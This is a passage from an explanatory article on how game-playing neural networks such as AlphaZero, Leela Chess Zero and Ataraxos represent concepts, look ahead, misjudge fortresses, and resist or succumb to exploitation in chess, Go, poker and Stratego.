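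Nim is also unusually hard to learn by association. A Nim program that gets one digit of the nim-sum wrong will usually lose, whereas a Go program that misses one of a group's ten liberties is still nearly right and may well choose the correct move. As in Nim, judging a large ring in Go can depend on distant parts of the board, but each liberty the program finds brings it closer to the right count. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), which announced the publication of Zhou and Riis's paper in the journal *Machine Learning*, presents the findings as a guide to where current methods struggle, not as a criticism of what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

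No grandmaster would find the best move in every legal chess position, so failing the expert standard can't show that a chess or Go program lacks something that strong human players have. In Nim, by contrast, anyone who knows the nim-sum can play perfectly on a board of any size, given enough time and paper. But people who have been taught the rule have a large advantage over the agents, which had to discover it from the results of their games.

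The seven-heap agent gives the no-understanding view less support than it might seem to, because that view is about agents that play well without the relevant concepts, and this agent hardly played better than chance. The Chomp agents are more relevant, because some of them played flawless games without having, or needing, the knowledge to play well from other positions. That leaves open whether such an agent must grasp the general principle to count as understanding the game. A true champion could have gaps in its knowledge without losing, because no opponent could force it into a position where they mattered. KataGo can lose because of its gaps, since even a weak opponent can lead it into a ring.

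## What chess networks represent inside

A Chomp agent can play flawless games while having learned little about Chomp, so winning doesn't reveal what a network has learned. Some researchers have therefore looked inside the networks, mostly in chess. Players have had names for the game's important ideas for centuries, and older chess programs contain formulas for many of them, so researchers have specific concepts to look for.

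### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Probing is the simplest method. Researchers freeze a network, record its activations on many positions, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some fact about each position from those activations. If a very simple probe succeeds, the network must hold the information in a form that is easy to read.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes such a search in AlphaZero's chess network. The researchers wrote 116 concepts themselves and added parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the program, used to evaluate positions. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores for less tangible things, such as the safety of the king. The probe for a numerical concept was

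$$g(\mathbf{z}_d) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_d + b$$

Here **z**<sub>*d*</sub> is the list of activations after the *d*-th of the network's 20 blocks of layers, and **w** and *b* are numbers that the probe learns. A penalty on large weights pushed each probe to use as few activations as possible. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on positions not used in training.

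These concepts depend only on the board position, so a probe might succeed even if the network had learned nothing about them. To check this, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw input and on a network with random parameters, and those probes usually did badly. For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low for the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. AlphaZero had learned to calculate many of the things that human players care about, although it had never seen a human game.

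The concepts also help to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning. When the researchers tried to predict the value head's output from piece counts alone, the best-fitting weights settled close to the usual textbook piece values after 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space mattered first, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered little until about 32,000 steps.

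Before he saw these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the copy from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material, which the copy from 16,000 steps lacked, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

These results count against the no-understanding view, on which the network would learn surface regularities instead of such concepts. But a probe only shows that information is present, and the network may not use it. For example, probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, from the early layers but not from the last block, and the score had almost no weight in predicting the value head's output. Probes also find only the concepts researchers choose to test for. When the researchers extracted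 patterns from the later layers without using human concepts, they could not explain most of those patterns.

The probe for Stockfish's total score badly overrated White in 12 positions, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search will play them out. AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected the capture, so the researchers suspected that the network looks ahead a little by itself.

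### Future moves in Leela's network

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network. In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy. Then they run it on the original again, but replace the activations in one small part of the network with those from the altered copy. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, that part held information the network was using.

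In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Leela Chess Zero's policy network, run without search. The version they studied had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. This 15-layer transformer keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time.

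In one example, White moves a knight to the square g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' turns. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 before it plays the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move. They dropped puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, because these might not require look-ahead, and puzzles that the full network got wrong. This left about 22,500. For each one, they tried small random changes to the board and picked one that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. Such a change should mainly disturb whatever Leela does beyond recognising obvious patterns.

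They measured the damage in log odds, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right move:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A fall of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%, and a fall of 1.5 takes it to 18%. The main results were:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the square where the third move lands (layer 10) | Log odds fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most important of the other squares |
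| Cut one link from that square to the first move's square | Log odds fall by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles | Much smaller effect from cutting the same component's other 4,095 links together |
| Block information about what the piece could do after the third move | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of longer puzzles | Little effect from blocking the same information for other types of piece |
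| Predict the third move with a probe | 92% correct | 15% with a random network |

(The comparison in the first row leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, since both matter for obvious reasons.)

The links in the table belong to attention heads, the components of a transformer that copy information between squares. One head in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's square to the first move's square, as if the network were using what it had calculated about the third move to choose the first. The researchers cut this link by setting one number, out of about 1.5 million like it, to zero. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a knight or a rook, and seem to help the network work out what that piece could do next.

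These tests are stronger evidence than a probe because they show that the network's choice depends on the information. They also make it unlikely that Leela only remembers positions. A memorised tactical pattern could still link g6 and h4 without the network working through the moves in order. The heads that follow piece movements make this less likely, but Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe the network's algorithm precisely.

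The choice of puzzles also favours look-ahead. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Leela may therefore play many ordinary positions with much less look-ahead.

### How far Leela looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles to test whether the same network also considers alternatives. When Cruz altered the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other, as a player comparing the two would.

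Cruz also looked for later moves. The fifth move, which is the player's third, affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh seems to be near the limit, because a probe could predict it only with low accuracy, though still better than a probe on a random network.

The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then continued on another square. When the opponent replied elsewhere, patching any single head had little effect. Look-ahead may therefore consist of several specialised routines. If so, a network could look ahead well in common positions but lack a routine for a rare one.

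### Solutions that the network finds and rejects

Leela sometimes finds the right move in an earlier layer but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network by passing each layer's activations to the policy head to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved by similar criteria. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are checkmates in two moves.

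The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on them, they found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles the network solved. The value head also rated the position after the right move higher in 97% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected excessive caution. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network preferred a quiet move. To measure caution, they took one of Stockfish's scores, such as the safety of the player's own king, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

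$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move *m*, *c* is the score, *s* is the current position, and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after the move. The early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's king safe and reduced the opponent's threats.

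The researchers then shifted the activations in the network's second-to-last layer so that the opponent's threats affected its output less. They calculated the direction of this shift from ordinary positions, not puzzles. With the shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that caution plays a part, but the shift may do more than recover solutions the network had already found. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so anything that makes the network more aggressive will help it solve more of them. But random shifts helped much less, which suggests that the direction of the shift matters.

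The last layer spoils some sacrifices, but it also makes ordinary play much stronger. In a tournament between the layers, the final output earned a rating of 2,268 and the layer before it only 1,670. One of the wins that Zhou and Riis saw Leela's policy head miss, a checkmate in two moves that begins with a queen sacrifice, fits this pattern.

Sandmann and colleagues also took the forgotten puzzles and ran on them the same search that produces Leela's training data. On average, 93% of the search's visits went to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, but the researchers think most never did. With enough search, the complete program also finds the right moves.

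The blind-spot view predicted roughly this combination of relevant knowledge and an identifiable fault that keeps a network from using that knowledge in some positions. But the researchers didn't work out how the network implements its caution, and they ran their causal tests on only one network.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Another test of whether a network has learned general ideas is whether people can learn them from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

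They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares the line of play it prefers with lines it rejects. They looked for a vector **v** that matches the network's activations better along the preferred line:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} > \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> and **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps most entries at zero and the concept as simple as possible.

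Many of the resulting vectors would be meaningless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered them. They used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They also tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

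The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the grandmasters'. This removed another 27.1% of the concepts.

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

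| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

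The sample is too small to show how well such teaching works. If the lessons made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight gains and two losses would occur by chance about one time in nine. All four players received the lessons, so there was no control group to show how much practice alone would have helped. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves. The study counted a solution as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, so the test measured how well the players could predict AlphaZero's choices.

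Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair. It suggests that AlphaZero's unusual moves follow patterns regular enough for an expert to pick up from a few examples. It doesn't show that each vector represents a single idea, because the grandmasters saw the moves rather than the network's activations, and the researchers could not say exactly what united the examples of one concept.

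### Different evaluations of equivalent positions

A player who understands the board should judge a position the same way however it is presented. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this idea to find mistakes in Leela without knowing the right evaluation of any position. If Leela gives two equivalent positions very different values, at least one of the values must be wrong.

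Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which Fluri and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 to +1. The researchers made four kinds of comparison:

- **Board transformations:** They rotated or reflected the board in positions without pawns or castling, where direction makes no difference.
- **Forced moves:** They compared the positions before and after a player made the only legal move.
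- **Recommended moves:** They compared the positions before and after the move that Leela considered best.
- **Mirrored positions:** They exchanged White's and Black's positions.

| Comparison | Positions tested | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
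| Mirrored positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Below 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White to force checkmate, and Leela's estimate fell to 0% after the move was played.

Leela did best on mirrored positions, probably because of its input format. Jenner and colleagues explain that the input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn that White and Black follow the same rules. The format doesn't provide a similar shortcut for rotated boards. The researchers also generated the pawnless positions at random, and such positions are rare in master games. The results suggest that Leela is most consistent in cases that its design or training covers.

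Increasing search to eight times as many visits reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modified positions to make Leela less consistent. At 1,600 visits, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Random testing can therefore make a program look safer than it would be against an opponent who searches for its weaknesses.

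Fluri and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in Stockfish, which uses a different search. Later tests suggest that deeper search can remove many of these failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Martin and co-authors reproduced earlier inconsistencies when Stockfish searched ten turns ahead. With deeper searches, the program became much more consistent, and for each position the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

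Leela's evaluations usually agree closely, so these failures don't show that it has no general knowledge of the board. They do show that it hasn't fully learned a symmetry that an amateur can state in a sentence. Fluri and colleagues did not test whether strong human players would judge the rotated positions consistently if they saw them separately. Six general-purpose language models that Hu and colleagues tested did far worse than Leela. Even the best model's evaluations were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of 500 rotated pairs, and the models often declared the rotated position illegal.

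### Penrose positions and fortresses

Programs misjudge some positions that a person can judge correctly at a glance. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break despite its extra pieces. In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose publicised an extreme example. Besides their kings, White has only four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, where the bishops can't attack it.

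An advantage in pieces this large almost always wins in ordinary games, so a program that has learned from them will tend to expect Black to win. Three bishops on squares of the same colour also hardly ever occur, because a player would have to promote pawns to bishops instead of queens.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, argue that AlphaZero struggles with such positions because it learns one way of playing well, which may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Humans are much weaker players overall but can solve most of these puzzles. The researchers tried to close the gap by training a team of different players inside one network, with an extra input that set which player the network acted as. Besides the usual reward for winning, all but one of the players earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their teammates.

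On five sets of difficult puzzles, the team solved significantly more than the ordinary AlphaZero, including some Penrose positions. The player without the bonus, on its own, also did better than AlphaZero. The team's highest scores count a puzzle as solved if any member solved it. In a real game, the program has to pick one move without being told which member is right, so the researchers also developed ways to choose among the members' moves. With these, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in ordinary games, enough to score about 57% against it.

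The improvement suggests that narrow experience causes part of the problem, as Tseng and colleagues suspected of KataGo. But Zahavy and colleagues gained little extra from more elaborate ways of choosing opponents, perhaps because cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors are rarer in chess.

Programs have improved on such positions, but Zahavy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some still confused modern engines, including Leela. Extra search may help less here than in the forgotten puzzles, where a few more moves lead to checkmate or win material. In a fortress, searching further mostly turns up more positions in which Black has the same extra pieces and still can't make progress.

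### Why look-ahead doesn't prevent blind spots

Jenner's and Cruz's results rule out the simplest version of the view that chess networks don't understand strategy, in which a network only recalls positions it has seen. Leela's choice of move depends on moves that could come later in the game, including in puzzles that a weaker network can't solve. But a player who looks ahead still has to judge the position at the end of each line.

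Suppose a value head gives Black a 95% chance of winning in every position of a fortress. Every move the program considers leads to another position with the same wrong estimate, so averaging thousands of these estimates still gives 95%. The program calculates the moves correctly but misjudges the resulting positions. KataGo makes a similar mistake when it searches thousands of positions and still evaluates a doomed ring as safe.

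The evidence of look-ahead comes mostly from short tactical sequences, while fortresses and rings depend on judging whole structures that rarely arose in training. A network can be good at short tactics and still misjudge these structures. The studies also examined only chess networks, so they don't show that KataGo looks ahead in the same way. Nobody has traced how KataGo's network turns its response to a ring into a judgement of whether the ring will live.

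## Poker, StarCraft and Stratego agents trained to be hard to exploit

AlphaZero's training method doesn't directly reward a program for being hard to exploit. KataGo practised mostly against copies of itself, which weren't trained to lure it into building a ring. This kind of practice fails more obviously in games with hidden information, because opponents can infer a predictable player's cards from how it plays. Researchers on these games therefore developed methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, or that train the agent against opponents trained only to beat it. If these methods work, the agents should avoid the kind of defeat KataGo suffered.

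### Why self-play can go in circles

Bluffing in poker shows the problem. Suppose that all the cards are out, the pot holds 10 chips, and a player can bet 10 more. The player is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent has to pay 10 chips to call the bet and wins 20 if it was a bluff. Calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 20 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 10 = 0$$

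The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less than this, and always call if the player bluffs more. Suppose two programs keep switching to whatever works best against each other. When the bettor never bluffs, the caller learns to fold to every bet. Bluffing then always succeeds, so the bettor starts to bluff with every worthless hand. The caller responds by calling every time, so bluffing loses money and the bettor stops.

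Chess and Go don't have this problem in the same form, because a perfect player can choose the same best move every time a position comes up. In poker, the right move depends on how often the player would have made it with other cards. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that plain self-play can therefore produce policies that are as exploitable as possible.

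### Regret, leagues and regularisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation, long the standard method in poker, keeps a running total at every decision point of how much more each action would have earned than the policy did. This total is the action's regret, *R*. The program then plays each action in proportion to its regret, ignoring negative totals:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

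If the regrets are 30 for calling, 10 for raising and −5 for folding, the program calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds. Two players who learn this way may still cycle through policies. Plain self-play keeps only the latest policy, but the average of all the policies the two players have used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

League training addresses the problem by training agents against varied opponents. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each player sees only part of the map. The agents first learned to imitate human games. The main agents then played against each other and against saved copies of earlier agents, while "main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, and "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole population. An exploiter could play as strangely as KataGo's adversary,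 as long as it won. The main agents then had to learn a defence, and they kept meeting saved copies of the exploiter, so they would lose games if they forgot it. Oriol Vinyals and co-authors reported in 2019 that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, which is very strong but not superhuman.

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, used regularised Nash dynamics. This method changes the payoffs so that a player loses something by departing from a reference policy. The penalty damps the cycles until play settles down. Training then makes the settled policy the new reference and repeats the process. A simpler relative, magnetic mirror descent, updates the policy as follows:

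$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\, q(A) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

Here *q*(*A*) is the estimated value of action *A*, ρ is a reference policy such as random play, π<sub>*t*</sub> is the current policy, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term favours actions that win, the term with α keeps the policy somewhat random, and the last term keeps each update small. In the bluffing example, the bettor would raise its bluffing rate gradually, and the caller could adjust before the rate rose too high.

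These remedies address a different problem from KataGo's trouble with rings. KataGo misjudges a kind of position it rarely met in training, and a method that stops two players from cycling through strategies won't necessarily lead them to such positions. The guarantee for counterfactual regret minimisation depends on a table with a separate entry for every decision point. A neural network has to generalise to positions it hasn't seen, so it can learn to bluff at the right rate and still play badly in some of them.

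League training comes closer to a remedy because its exploiters search for positions that the main agents handle badly. Tseng and colleagues tried a similar approach on KataGo, running nine rounds of attack and defence with a single exploiter at a time, but new adversaries still beat the resulting agent. A larger league might do better.

### Early tests in poker and Go

The leading poker programs of the mid-2010s were designed to play close to an equilibrium, but a very simple opponent beat them badly. They played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with over 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. That is too many to list in a table, so their developers solved a smaller version of the game, in which hands of similar strength were treated as identical and players could choose from only a few bet sizes. During a match, the program looked up the most similar situation in the smaller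 game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested these programs with a method called local best response. The responder knows how the program would play each of its 1,326 possible private hands. After every action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand. It then estimates the value of each possible bet as if nobody will bet again:

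$$U(a) = fP + (1 - f)\,\bigl[w(P + a) - (1 - w)(c + a)\bigr]$$

*P* is the size of the pot, *c* is the cost of calling and *a* is the extra amount bet. The program folds with probability *f*, and *w* is the responder's chance of winning if the program doesn't fold. In the earlier example, the pot holds 10 chips and the bet is 10. If the program folds 70% of the time, betting even with a worthless hand gains the responder 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 chips on average, so the responder bluffs.

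The responder won the following amounts, in big blinds per hand. The larger wins came when the researchers made it wait until the last two betting rounds before using the formula.

| Program | Responder may only fold or call | Responder's best result with bets |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 (2016) | 0.41 | 3.30 |
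| Exact cards, few bet sizes | −0.42 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches against each other. Those results did not indicate that the programs could lose more than a hundred times as much to a different opponent. Slumbot beat Act1 when the two played each other, but the responder won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

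These weaknesses went beyond a few odd situations. The responder beat all four competition programs without ever betting, mostly because the programs treated different hands as the same. They had come close to an equilibrium of the smaller game, but that doesn't protect a program in the real one.

The program in the last row distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When the responder had to use the same bet sizes, the responder lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a full best response would have won 0.09. A program can therefore do very well on this test and still be exploitable.

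DeepStack is a program that works out its strategy afresh as each hand unfolds. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response lost to it by over 0.35 big blinds per hand. DeepStack clearly lacked the weaknesses that made earlier programs easy targets, but its developers acknowledged that an opponent that looked further ahead might find other weaknesses.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker formula with a value network that the responder learns. Without poker-specific tuning, their responder won 1.26 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Before the attacks on KataGo, they also attacked two Go programs they had trained with AlphaZero's method. The two programs differed only in how their value heads learned. The stronger program won about 77% of the games between them, but it lost to the responder in about 40% of games, compared with 20% for the weaker program.

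Even those figures greatly understated the weakness. The responder's win rate reached around 90% after the researchers trained it first against a program with one visit a move, then raised the number of visits in stages to 800. Wang and colleagues report 90% against the network without search and 65% at 800 visits. The programs had changed little or not at all between the tests, so the low early figures mostly reflected the responder's training.

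### Exact measurements in small games

Rudolph and colleagues chose five games that are far larger than Leduc poker but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so they didn't have to rely on a trained attacker. One is phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks and discover an occupied square only by trying to play there. The largest game has about 27 million information states, meaning distinct situations as they appear to a player. The researchers' software can calculate a policy's exploitability in under two minutes on an ordinary computer.

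One study compared three general-purpose training methods with four specialised ones, including regularised Nash dynamics and a method based on counterfactual regret. The general-purpose methods were magnetic mirror descent and two standard policy-gradient algorithms, which raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Across 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings, the specialised methods did not outperform the general-purpose ones.

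This doesn't mean that unmodified self-play is safe, because the general-purpose methods also keep the policy random and limit the size of each update, as magnetic mirror descent does. The researchers suspect that these methods did badly in earlier comparisons because they were poorly tuned, and in particular because they used too little randomness. Samuel Sokota, a co-author, helped to develop magnetic mirror descent, so he had an interest in the result. But the paper includes every run and its measurements are exact, so the result is much easier to check than that of a tournament between programs.

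The result may not carry over to much larger games, where an agent will not have seen most positions in training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It describes an agent trained by policy-gradient self-play to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on a public server. Many people could therefore look for a weakness, though none could practise against the agent as intensively as a trained adversary could.

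### How search changed an attack on a card-game agent

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, September 2026) describes a case in which an agent's match results did not reflect its resistance to attack. The agent, ByteRL, was the 2022 champion of Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions in which players build 30-card decks and then fight with them. ByteRL plays straight from its network, without search. Other researchers had already trained an opponent that beat it about 90% of the time.

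Rubin trained a network to imitate the competition's runner-up and added a search. The search finds promising plans for the whole turn, then samples possible sets of hidden cards. It scores each plan against every sample, after one reply by the opponent, and picks the plan with the best average score. This method is theoretically unsound because it treats a game of hidden information as a collection of games in which the cards are known, so it can undervalue hiding information. The agent still beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games, compared with only 26.8% without search.

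Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each agent for 250 rounds. By the end, the attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against a version of the new agent that sampled 16 sets of hidden cards. Rubin concludes that closely matched agents can differ by 28 percentage points in how often an attacker trained against them wins.

The two agents in that comparison were probably less evenly matched than the 51.35% result suggests. During the attacks, the searching agent had the exact list of cards in its opponent's deck, which it did not have in the 51.35% match. In a separate test where it had the list, it beat ByteRL in 59.6% of games. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the extra information or from greater playing strength.

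Search seems to have made the agent harder to attack, as it did with KataGo, but more search didn't always help. When the agent sampled 64 sets of cards, the attacker's win rate rose to 69.3%. Both versions still lost most of their games to the attacker, and the attacker may not have found their worst weaknesses.

### Ataraxos and Stratego

Ataraxos is the strongest example so far of an agent that combines regularised self-play with search in a large game of hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both are revealed and the higher rank usually wins. There are over 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, so no program can list them all the way DeepStack can list poker hands.

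DeepNash only partly mastered Stratego. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among players on the Gravon website. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most top players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program that never adapted. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

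Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for less than $8,000, while they estimate that training DeepNash would cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. Both learned from self-play, with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then weaker regularisation and smaller updates later. If the researchers reduced the regularisation too quickly, the agent's play lost its variety and often became easy to exploit.

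A third network, the belief network, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It trained on games that the finished agent played against itself, where the identity of every piece was known. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, so it doesn't, for example, place the opponent's only Marshal on two squares.

Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from the belief network. With 25 legal moves to consider, it would draw about 40 arrangements and try every move in each of them, which makes 1,000 trials. In each trial, the move network continues the game for both sides until 40 moves have been played, and its value output then estimates who is winning. The average over the trials gives each move a value, *q̂*. Ataraxos then makes one more update of the kind it made in training, but only for the current decision:

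$$\pi_{\text{search}} \propto \left[e^{\hat{q}}\,\rho^{\alpha}\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the move network's policy and ρ is again close to random play. The constants are α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but the search estimates B's value to be 0.05 higher on a scale from −1 to +1. If ρ gives the two moves equal probability, Ataraxos plays B about 73% of the time and A about 27%, so it favors the move the search rates higher without becoming completely predictable.

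The researchers measured what each part of the search contributes:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the move network (β = 0) | 1,733 |

The last version is much weaker than the network without any search. In the trials, the move network plays the opponent's side, so an unrestrained search finds moves that work against that network's tendencies but fail against other opponents, like always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors.

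### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the match to July 2025 and the study's publication in *Nature* to October 2026. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

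The match was partly a test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to study its play between games. He also received an extra $100 for each win. He had longer to learn in Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against the Barrage agent without search, losing 26–21 with three draws, and then 50 against the version with search, losing 31–14 with five draws. Both versions of the agent arranged their pieces the same way, so what he learned in the first 50 games should have helped him in the next 50.

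Ataraxos had trained without human games, and its games against itself were much longer than games between people and ended in draws far more often. Niemeijer must have led it into many unfamiliar situations, and it played well in them. This is better evidence of general skill than a win over a copy of itself would be.

But Sokota and colleagues don't report training an adversary against Ataraxos, and human opponents are a poor substitute for one. Professionals studied with KataGo for years without exploiting its weakness. Sokota and colleagues also compared 22 copies of Ataraxos saved during training and found that later ones generally beat earlier ones. This suggests training avoided large cycles, but an adversary outside that group could still exploit every copy.

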